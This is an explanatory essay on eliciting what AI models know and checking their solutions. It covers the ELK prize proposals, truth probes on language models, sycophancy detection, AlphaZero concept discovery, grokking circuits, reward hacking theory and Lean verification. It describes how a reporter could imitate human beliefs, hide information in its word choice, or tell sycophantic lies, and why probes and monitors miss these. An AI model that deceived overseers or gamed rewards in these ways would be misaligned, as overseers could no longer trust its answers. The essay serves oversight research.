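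"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late, such as the finished video. This penalty can fail if a robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond for ever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Tampering with the camera settles that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will steal it. A reporter penalised for reading later results can stop at that point and answer that the diamond is safe, even if the robber goes on to steal it.

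In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, and gave a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

Several entrants suggested rewarding varied answers. When two futures produce the same video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen, the translator can give different answers, but a simulator working only from the video must give the same answer for both. However, a simulator can also use the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers, and report a random choice among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers then vary without tracking what happened to the diamond.

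A more promising group of proposals rewarded answers that a second AI could use, for example to reconstruct the predictor's activations. A reporter could earn that reward by encoding the information in its choice of words, so the better proposals restricted the wording or checked the answers for consistency. Even then, the reporter might encode information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as those about events on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to some of these proposals because its counterexample needed an extra pessimistic assumption, that such a code would be easy to compute.

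Another prize proposal was to train the model on the judgements of increasingly careful overseers and then ask for the judgement of a perfect one. The objection is that the model might instead give the judgement of an overseer slightly more careful than any in the data, whom a clever enough theft would still fool. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a similar method for language models: telling the model during training how good its oversight is, then specifying an ideal evaluator once the model is in use. The same objection seems to apply, since training cannot include any judgements from an ideal evaluator.

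### When no human word fits

The reporter's task is harder if the model's concepts do not match people's. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or model uses to represent the world. In an ontology mismatch, the model may categorise the world so that no human term has a clean counterpart. The predictor that tracks points in space is a mild case, because a short rule converts its variables into the location of the diamond. A model that represented the room as fluctuating physical fields would need a much longer rule. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which some of the model's computation uses nothing that people would recognise as concepts.

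Some questions can be answered despite a mismatch. Suppose someone asks such a physical model whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. The model may have no variable for a lasting object, but people use "the same chair" to explain why the chair looks the same. If somebody has secretly swapped it for a copy, that explanation is wrong, and an honest reporter should not give it. The reporter can therefore be right or wrong even if the model has no variable for the chair.

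Sometimes the human concept is defective. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and a model that represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the best answer to "Was there miasma?" may be yes, because the overseers use the word for whatever makes people fall ill together. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, the answer should be no. But the overseers' idea of miasma is too vague to settle many other cases, and Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a clear failure.

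All this assumes that people's ontology and the model's overlap somewhere. There is good reason to expect some overlap, since both are used to predict the same world. Whether a thief has taken the diamond affects what many cameras will show, so a model that did not track this would usually predict worse. But training might find a way to make the same predictions without tracking the diamond. Christiano and colleagues imagine, for example, an AI that forecasts the long-term course of a society from principles that never refer to what any individual believes or wants.

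If the overlap exists but is complicated, a direct translator exists but is hard to find. One proposal, imitative generalization, would search for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions, then let people use the new picture to label the hard cases. But the best picture might not include diamonds, so people who adopted it could predict the video without knowing whether anyone had stolen anything. Christiano and colleagues hope that people who examined such a picture would recognise which parts correspond to familiar objects, and that the match might "click into place". They admit this hope is not enough until someone can say how people would know a match was correct.

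If the model's concepts do not overlap with people's, no translator exists. The model's state would not settle whether the diamond was there, so a reporter would have to infer the answer itself. People would have no standard for calling one such reporter honest and another dishonest unless they first learned the model's concepts, as Krenn did with his program's solution. The sceptic's argument would then apply in full again. This lack of overlap seems unlikely for events as plain as a theft or a collapsed bridge, but it is easier to imagine for consequences that people have not yet learned to name.

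Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave out many of those consequences. In what they call narrow elicitation, people ask only questions they already understand, with answers that would be clear to anyone who knew the facts. Their example is a ten-second advertisement designed so cleverly that, five years later, a viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips. A narrow reporter would not flag it, because the viewer never notices anything wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking the model about other futures that looked just as good to the viewer beforehand, with a different advertisement in each. If the viewer wants paperclips in only one of them, that future is suspect. They describe this as a best guess that needs much more work.

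### Looking for the truth in activations

Experiments on real language models have mostly replaced the reporter with a probe trained on the model's activations. Burns and colleagues introduced a method in 2022 called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which aims to find what a model takes to be true without any human labels. It takes a yes-or-no question and appends "yes" to one copy and "no" to another. The probe reads the activations for each copy and gives a probability that it is true, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second. Training minimises the average of

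[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second pushes one of them towards 0, which stops the probe from answering 50% every time. Since people supply no labels for this step, the probe cannot learn their mistakes from them. Across ten datasets, CCS answered more accurately than the model did when asked directly.

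However, a statement can differ from its opposite in properties other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 demonstration of this by Farquhar and others. When a prompt mentioned a character's opinion, CCS could find whether the answer agreed with the character instead of whether it was correct. This failure closely resembles the human simulator, which also reports what somebody believes.

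Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested more directly whether a probe would follow the truth or the model's output. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. When checking addition, for instance, a model given the name Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They made 12 such datasets and labelled the easiest quarter of the questions in each one easy and the hardest quarter hard.

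The researchers then trained probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts, where the model's answer is usually the true one. A probe could fit these labels well by learning either the truth or the model's answer, just as either reporter could fit its training data. The researchers could tell which the probe had learned by testing it on hard questions in Bob's prompts, where the model's answers were often false.

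Mallen and colleagues measured the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that a probe recovered:

(AUC of the probe − AUC of the floor)/(AUC of the ceiling − AUC of the floor).

On hard questions, a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts set the ceiling with an AUC of 0.87, and a probe trained on Bob's false labels in Bob's prompts set the floor at 0.53. The best method reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

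| Probe | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained with labels, reading the "yes" and "no" copies together | 75% |
| Trained with labels, reading the question alone | 68% |
| CCS, trained on easy questions from Alice's prompts | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

When difficulty was not an issue, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between Alice's prompts and Bob's. Probes worked best in the model's middle layers. In later layers they sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give, so the choice of layer could determine whether an auditor's probe reported what the model knew or just what it was going to say. The last row is disappointing for CCS. The method needs no labels, so it should have benefited from questions that nobody can label, but those questions made it much worse.

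Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that learned the probes' normal readings on Alice's easy questions and raised an alarm when the readings looked different. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's easy ones with an AUC of up to 0.95. Overseers could use an alarm like this to decide when to distrust an answer, even if nobody could say what was wrong with it.

These results are encouraging, but the experiment was easier than the SmartVault problem in two respects. The researchers had trained each model to give true answers for Alice, so its activations were likely to represent those answers clearly. Bob's errors also follow crude rules, whereas a human simulator would reproduce a careful overseer's beliefs, which are usually true.

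### Truth and what people expect to hear

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tested whether such methods still find the truth when something else is more prominent in the model's activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Pretrained models are far better than people at predicting a blogger's gender from their writing, and on this task the method drew on the model's ability better than human labels did. The researchers then invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model had no way of knowing about this preference. An unsupervised method can only bring out distinctions that the model already makes, and the one the designers intend may not be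 among them.

Canavan and colleagues built harder tests around three conditions auditors are likely to meet. The first test used statements from a fact-checking website, and the prompt asked either whether each statement was factually correct or what its political leaning was. Most methods found the political leaning whichever question the prompt asked. In the second test, 99% or all of the computer commands in the training data were safe, as might be the case for an auditor looking for rare malicious code. The third mixed mathematics with political value judgements to see whether the methods would be less confident about questions without a factual answer.

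Every existing method that Canavan and colleagues tried did significantly worse under these conditions, and none was reliable on any of the three challenges. Adding labelled examples of an easier task, or combining several probes in the hope that one tracked the truth, only partly helped.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, came closer to separating the direct translator from the human simulator. They trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds, including facts, logic and events in fiction. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others. To test the probes on flattery, they asked a model a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. When the model switched to agree with the user, they counted the new answer as a lie. The probes were barely better than chance at recognising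 these lies, with an AUC of about 0.55.

A probe trained on all the kinds of statement, including flattery, did well on all of them. The activations therefore contained a truth signal common to all these kinds, but the researchers needed labelled examples of flattery to find it. An auditor trying to find undetectable tampering has no such examples. Training a language model further to make it a chat assistant seems to make flattery harder to recognise with probes trained on other kinds of truth. Those probes had an AUC of 0.74 on flattery in the original version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.62 in its chat version.

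When Ying and colleagues shifted the model's activations along the direction that tracked truth in general, its accuracy fell slightly, while shifting them along directions specific to one kind of truth improved it. This is another reason for caution, because the general signal may play no part in how the model reaches its answers. If so, it would lack one of the signs Christiano and colleagues use to recognise knowledge, which is that it improves the model's predictions.

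*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese language models that give false answers on censored subjects. This is a more natural test than Alice and Bob because the researchers did not plant the secrets. Three leading open models had honesty scores below 30%, and the two best techniques raised them notably without access to the models' internals. However, the test relies on the researchers already knowing the facts that the models are concealing, so that they can tell when a technique has worked. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences, have the same limit when nobody can check the sentences.

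As of 2026, auditors can often extract what a model knows when they have some way to confirm it, but no method reliably picks out the truth when the model also represents something more prominent. Any claim that a probe keeps working on questions nobody can answer is still an extrapolation. In the flattery results, a probe that had worked on five kinds of truth failed on a new kind of falsehood.

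Mallen and colleagues point out that even an unreliable reporter could be very useful if it does not make the same mistakes as people. Suppose overseers recognise one bad plan in a hundred, and a reporter independently flags three in four. Together they miss 0.99 × 0.25 of the bad plans, or about 25%. After 10,000 plans with no alarm, the 3/n rule, corrected for these misses, would put the upper limit on the share of bad plans at about 0.04%, compared with 3% for the overseers alone. A perfect human simulator would flag only the plans that the overseers already recognise, so the limit would stay at 3%. To tell which kind of reporter they have, an auditor needs some bad plans that people missed and later identified, and the most sophisticated plans are the least likely to be among them.

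## Recovering concepts and algorithms that people did not have

When a model's concepts have no clean human counterpart, people would have to learn them from the model before they could describe or judge its solutions. Chess is a good test case because players have written down their ideas for centuries and computers have long played better than any human. Researchers have concentrated on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

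### Human concepts in a self-taught program

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) first asked how much of the program's chess was already familiar to people. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it could not have copied human concepts. The researchers defined a concept as a function that turns a chess position into a number. These functions range from simple ones, such as giving 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise, to complicated ones, such as the overall score assigned by Stockfish 8, a chess program with evaluation rules written by people.

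For each concept and each layer of the network, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. The probe predicts c as w·z + b, where z is the list of 16,384 activations in that layer, and training minimises

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|).

The second term pushes most of the weights in w to zero, which makes it hard for the probe to construct a complicated concept that the network lacks.

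The probes found many human concepts, including whether the opponent threatens checkmate. They predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. An r² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the raw board, so the network had partly computed them. Others, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, were hard to predict from any layer.

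Probing cannot reveal an unknown concept, because somebody has to supply the concept's value for every training position, and nobody can do that for a concept they haven't thought of. McGrath and colleagues point out that even a successful probe cannot distinguish the concept from something else in the network that usually accompanies it.

A probe's mistakes can still be clues to what the human concept leaves out. The researchers examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe scored White higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can leave out such a capture because its search will find it, but AlphaZero's network apparently has to take it into account. An auditor could find a difference like this without naming it first, but would have to start from a human concept close to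 the model's.

### Finding a concept without a name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, replaced human labels with AlphaZero's own choices. Before each move the program searches a tree of possible continuations and settles on the one it rates best. They assumed that a concept often explains this choice, and looked for it as follows:

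1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move. The difference probably depends on something the program learned late in training.
2. For each position, they recorded the continuation AlphaZero chose and several weaker ones it had considered.
3. They searched for a direction v in the network's activations that is stronger along the chosen continuation than along the others. At every move t, it must satisfy v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations on the chosen and the weaker continuation. Among the directions that do, they preferred the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁, leaving aside the useless answer v = 0.
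4. They collected other positions where the same v separates AlphaZero's choice from the alternatives. These positions, which they call prototypes, serve as examples of the concept.

Reversing the inequality finds concepts that a continuation avoids, such as the loss of a piece.

Schut and colleagues concentrated on layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games. In one layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games. The extra directions suggest that AlphaZero's play contains something that human play lacks, but they are not evidence that it is useful.

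### What the filters remove

Most vectors found this way are useless because they may represent a familiar idea or fit only a single position, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first filter kept concepts that another learner could use. The learner was the most recent version of AlphaZero that still chose the finished program's best move on fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. It was trained on some of the prototypes and tested on the rest. This improved its play on the concept much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes raised it to a level that would have taken at least 10,000 rounds of ordinary training.

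The second filter measured novelty. The researchers rebuilt v as closely as they could from k directions taken from human games, and again from k directions taken from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors,

‖v − v_human‖² − ‖v − v_AlphaZero‖²,

and they kept v only if the error was smaller with AlphaZero's directions for every k they tried.

The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% to their choice of student, so it is not the share of concepts that proved impossible to teach. But the procedure discards any concept that fails to help the student, so the grandmasters in the next stage saw only concepts that had passed a test of teachability. Their results could show that some of AlphaZero's concepts can be taught, but not that all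 can. The discarded vectors may be noise, or they may include concepts that no person could learn. The method also misses any concept that a single direction in the activations cannot represent.

### Four grandmasters

The four participants were among the best players in the world, and each held or had held a world title. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept.

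| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four improved. Results rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. With these counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests.

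It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have encouraged them to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues think players at this level are less susceptible to this. The grandmasters' progress, unlike the student network's, could not be compared with practice on random positions. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty too. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

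One of the concepts combined a provocation with a queen sacrifice. Players know both ideas, but the combination was new to the grandmaster. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seems to waste a move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before study and two of the four after it.

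Studying a concept did not always help players find AlphaZero's moves. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a concept that favours space on the board over extra pieces. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying this concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards.

The successful cases matter because the grandmasters learned from examples alone. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop's detour as exploiting weaknesses for long-term goals, but admit that their wording may not capture it. People can apparently acquire a concept before anyone can describe it, as when a person learns to recognise a face. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar test for any machine concept, in which people predict the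 concept's value on new examples and compare their answers with the machine's. An inspector who can reliably say where the concept applies has a description of a kind, even without putting it into words, though it is not easy to pass on to a colleague.

### A network that adds by turning

A few concept vectors leave most of AlphaZero unexplained, but researchers have tried to recover the whole algorithm from much smaller networks. The best-known case is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studied a small network, built like a language model, that learned addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where the count starts again at 0 after 112. The network was trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those answers, but it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly only after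 about 10,000 passes through the data.

Nobody had told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues found that it turns numbers into angles:

1. For a modulus P and a chosen whole number k, it represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P, and does the same for b.
2. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
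3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. It repeats this for several values of k, called frequencies, and adds up the scores.

For example, we can add 5 and 4 on a clock with seven hours. With k = 1, each hour is a turn of about 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. Their sum is 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, or two hours. This is the right answer, since 9 − 7 = 2. The table gives the scores for every possible answer with k = 1 and k = 2.

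| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads the next best by only 0.38. The second frequency increases the lead to 1.60, because a wrong answer that scores nearly as well as the right one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. On a clock with 113 hours, the lead with a single frequency would be less than 0.002. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed mainly used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

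The network's designers did not have this algorithm, and no programmer would have written addition this way, but the concepts needed to describe it were centuries old and in textbooks. This case therefore shows that people can recover an unexpected method, but not that they can recover one built from concepts they lack.

### The wrong mathematics can hide a pattern

Familiar concepts help only if the researcher picks the right ones. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a repeating pattern into simple waves, to a network that adds, and found that the network needs only a few waves. When researchers applied the same transform to networks that multiply modulo a prime, they found a dense mixture of waves, which suggested a different and less intelligible algorithm.

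*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mixture came from the tool. Multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents if every number is written as a power of a suitable base. On the seven-hour clock, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. Since 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth, 4 × 5 is the ninth, which is the same as the third, 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, because 20 is 6 more than two sevens. When the researchers used a version of the Fourier transform designed for multiplication, only a few waves remained and the algorithm became readable.

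An inspector with only the first transform could have concluded that people would never understand how the network multiplied, even though the evidence was in the weights and the relevant mathematics already existed. Another expert may be able to recognise a solution that looks unrecognisable, which gives some hope of understanding the bridge model, whose pattern is thousands of terms long. However, there is no general way to tell which mathematics to try, or when to stop trying.

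### Two explanations of the same network

A pattern that looks clear can also mislead. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) extended the work on addition to networks that learn other mathematical operations, one of which is combining shuffles. Shuffling five cards one way and then another has the same effect as some single shuffle, and the network has to output that single shuffle. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards and 720 ways to shuffle six.

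Their proposed explanation extends the idea of adding angles. As *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises it, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a table of numbers that transforms other numbers, and imitates multiplying these matrices.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same experiment and came to what they call completely different conclusions. They plotted the inputs to individual neurons and found that almost every neuron received only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, which is a set of shuffles with something in common, such as all those that send a particular card to the same place.

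In their account, a typical neuron helps to decide whether the card that starts in one given place finishes in another. This happens when the first shuffle moves the card to some middle place and the second moves it from there to the finish. The neuron adds two numbers:

- The first depends on where the first shuffle puts the card. It is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for the five possible places.
- The second depends on which place the second shuffle would take a card from to reach the finish. For the same five places it is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4.

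The sum is zero only when the two places match. The neuron outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so it detects half of the mismatches. Another neuron with the signs reversed detects the other half. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards.

Two careful teams read the same kind of network very differently, partly because the evidence for one explanation can also be evidence for the other. A shuffle of five cards can be written as a 5 by 5 matrix, with a 1 wherever a card moves from one place to another and 0 everywhere else. Any number that depends only on where one card goes is a weighted sum of entries in this matrix. Researchers who search the weights for matrix entries will therefore find some, even if the network sorts shuffles into cosets and never multiplies a matrix.

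Stander and colleagues support their account with experiments on the network, and say it took them extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations diverged. Although they claim to have explained the whole network, they say it is incredibly difficult to be confident about such explanations, even in a setting this simple and well understood. An auditor of a large language model has far less prior knowledge to rely on, since no textbook covers the model's task.

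Different networks can also learn the same task by different methods. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites modular-addition networks that do not use the trigonometric identities and that lack attention, which language models use to combine information from different words. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that changing the training settings can be enough to change the method. Yet *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network trained on pictures of numbers also learned to add by trigonometry. An auditor who has explained one version of a model therefore cannot assume that the explanation still holds after the developer retrains it, even if both versions give the same answers in every test.

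### Checking an explanation without trusting intuition

One way to check an explanation is to change the part of the network it describes. If the explanation is right, the output should change as expected. When Nanda and colleagues removed the main frequencies from their network, its accuracy fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of the frequencies, it did slightly better than before. They also replaced the network's raw scores with the weighted sum of cosines given by their explanation, and its error went down.

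In a similar test with familiar concepts, described in the preprint on AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues strengthened a concept's direction in the activations while AlphaZero solved puzzles on that theme. AlphaZero found the right move more often. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the direction affects play.

Interventions have limits, though. If two explanations both treat a component as essential, removing it supports both equally. Telling them apart requires an experiment where they predict different results, which nobody can design until both explanations exist. Changing one concept by itself may also be impossible. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move without exposing its king to check, where removing the threat to the queen would change several other facts about the position. They also warn that editing activations directly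 can put a network into a state it never reaches in normal use, making its output meaningless.

A stricter check is to use the explanation in a mathematical proof, as Gross and colleagues proposed in 2024. In the seven-hour clock example, the formula with two frequencies scores the right answer about 1.6 or more above every other answer. Suppose someone can show from the weights that the network's scores never differ from the formula's by more than 0.75. In the worst case, the right answer's score is 0.75 lower and another answer's is 0.75 higher, which narrows the gap by 1.5 and still leaves the right answer ahead. This proves that the network is correct on all 49 pairs of numbers without running it on any of them.

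Running the network on all 49 pairs would give the same result without any understanding, so the proof shows understanding only if it takes less work. Here the explanation saves work because the scores depend only on a + b − c, so one comparison of seven answers covers every pair. Understanding can therefore be measured by how much work the proof saves and how close the proven accuracy is to the real accuracy. A vague explanation such as "the network uses repeating patterns" saves no work. If an explanation is false, its formula differs greatly from the real scores and the proof fails.

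But a proof can also fail when the explanation is right. Small unexplained differences can grow from layer to layer, like the widening ranges in formal verification, until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. A successful proof doesn't rule out other explanations either, since a different description of the same weights might support its own proof. The method also requires an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for addition but not for whether a bridge needs repair.

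### Learning a concept is not the same as approving of it

The chess study also shows why recovering a concept does not settle whether the designers intended its use. Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's. If AlphaZero had a blind spot like KataGo's neglect of large rings of stones, the same method might have extracted the bad habit, classified it as teachable and novel, and given the grandmasters higher scores for adopting it. The scores measure how well the players learned to agree with AlphaZero, which is good only to the extent that AlphaZero is right.

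This is a small problem in chess, because anybody can play out a line and see who wins. The grandmasters could check the queen sacrifice by following the moves and comparing the positions with and without the advanced pawn. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly for this reason, and note that such checks are harder at the frontiers of science and medicine. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites their study as a rare example of interpretability with a concrete and tested use, but also says that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. A radiologist could learn to spot a model's pattern as reliably as the model does without knowing whether the pattern is clinically relevant.

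The engineers with the bridge model would be in the same position. After enough examples, they might be able to recognise the model's pattern in a new recording and predict which bridges the model will flag, but that alone would not tell them what the pattern tracks. They could, however, look for the pattern where the model has never been used. If it also appeared on a new bridge with sound steel, or only when one particular crew made the recordings, they would have a reason to reject the model that they could not have found in its weights.

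## Checking that the specification says what was meant

The engineers with the bridge model could also look for its fault in the repair records it learned from. In training, a bridge counted as needing repair if a crew had repaired it. An engineer might recall that crews sometimes repaired sound bridges to use up a budget while cracked ones waited. That would expose a flaw in the training labels without anyone having to understand the pattern the model learned.

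Validation means checking a specification against what the designers intended, and it can work where inspecting the solution fails. If a specification captured everything the designers wanted, any solution that met it would be acceptable, even one that no person could follow. The designers would only have to judge the specification, which people wrote and can read. However, the specification has to rule out bad solutions that nobody has thought of.

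### How close a reward has to be

Designers might hope that a reward only needs to be roughly right. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that hope is justified. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

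J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the reward used in training and R₂ is what the designers value, switching from π to π′ raises the score but makes the outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Cleaning each room has some value to the owner and earns the robot some reward.

| Worth to the owner (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Reward | Hackable? | Switch that earns more but is worth less |
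|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | From bedroom and kitchen to attic alone |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | From kitchen alone to attic and bedroom |

The reward in the first row assigns no value to the kitchen and is still safe, while the one in the last row fails because it assigns the kitchen slightly too much value.

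The safe rows are safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. The first row is no longer safe if the robot can also choose at random whether to clean. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, gets a reward of 0 and is worth 1 to its owner. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, gets an average reward of 0.1 and is worth 0.1. Training on this reward would select the second robot, although it is worth a tenth as much to the owner.

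The same thing happens in general because expected reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where F(s, a) counts how often the policy takes action a in situation s, usually giving later occasions less weight. A policy that acts by chance can change these counts by tiny amounts in many directions. Unless the two reward functions agree on which changes are improvements, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all policies that may act by chance, an unhackable pair must rank every policy identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same value. A reward that values every policy equally cannot train anything.

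Leaving out poor or erratic policies does not help. The result still holds for all policies within a fixed margin of the best, and for all policies that nearly always act the same way in the same situation, because both sets leave room for small changes.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that some non-constant reward other than the true one is safe to optimise. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails if the policies' counts all lie on one line. With only two policies of unequal value, for example, another reward can only rank them the same way, which is nothing new, or reverse or tie them, which is not useful.

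*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is not hackable relative to a short list of two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired reward. But if a designer can list every policy that training might produce, none of them will be a surprise.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of an unhackable reward too restrictive, and argues that reward hacking should mean the true reward falls below some threshold. Skalse and colleagues partly agree, noting that a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. An agent learning to wash dishes could solve climate change instead and earn nothing for it, but training is very unlikely to find that policy. They cite experiments in which other researchers deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings. Optimising those rewards led to hacking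 in five of the settings.

The theorem still means that a validator cannot approve a reward just because it is nearly right. The validator must also forecast which policies training will reach. Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable, and advise developers to validate the trained policy before deploying it. That again requires people to inspect a solution they may not understand.

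### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematics is the easiest case for validation, because a statement can be exact and a proof of it is either valid or not. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. A person only has to check that the statement, with the definitions it uses, is the theorem they meant, and doesn't have to follow the proof.

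Checking only the formal statement can spare people from reading a very long proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated recent proofs about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Two of these problems took 14,592 lines. The paper argues that when AI has helped to discover a proof, the machine-checked version, rather than the prose, guarantees that the argument is correct. If the formal statement says what was meant, this answers the sceptic, because a solution that people can't understand has passed a test that captures the intent.

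But the statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so someone who writes m − n = 0 to mean that m and n are equal has said only that m is no larger than n. Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof have another loophole. If asked for the smallest number with a certain property, a solver could answer "the smallest number with that property", and prove this correct by showing that such a number exists.

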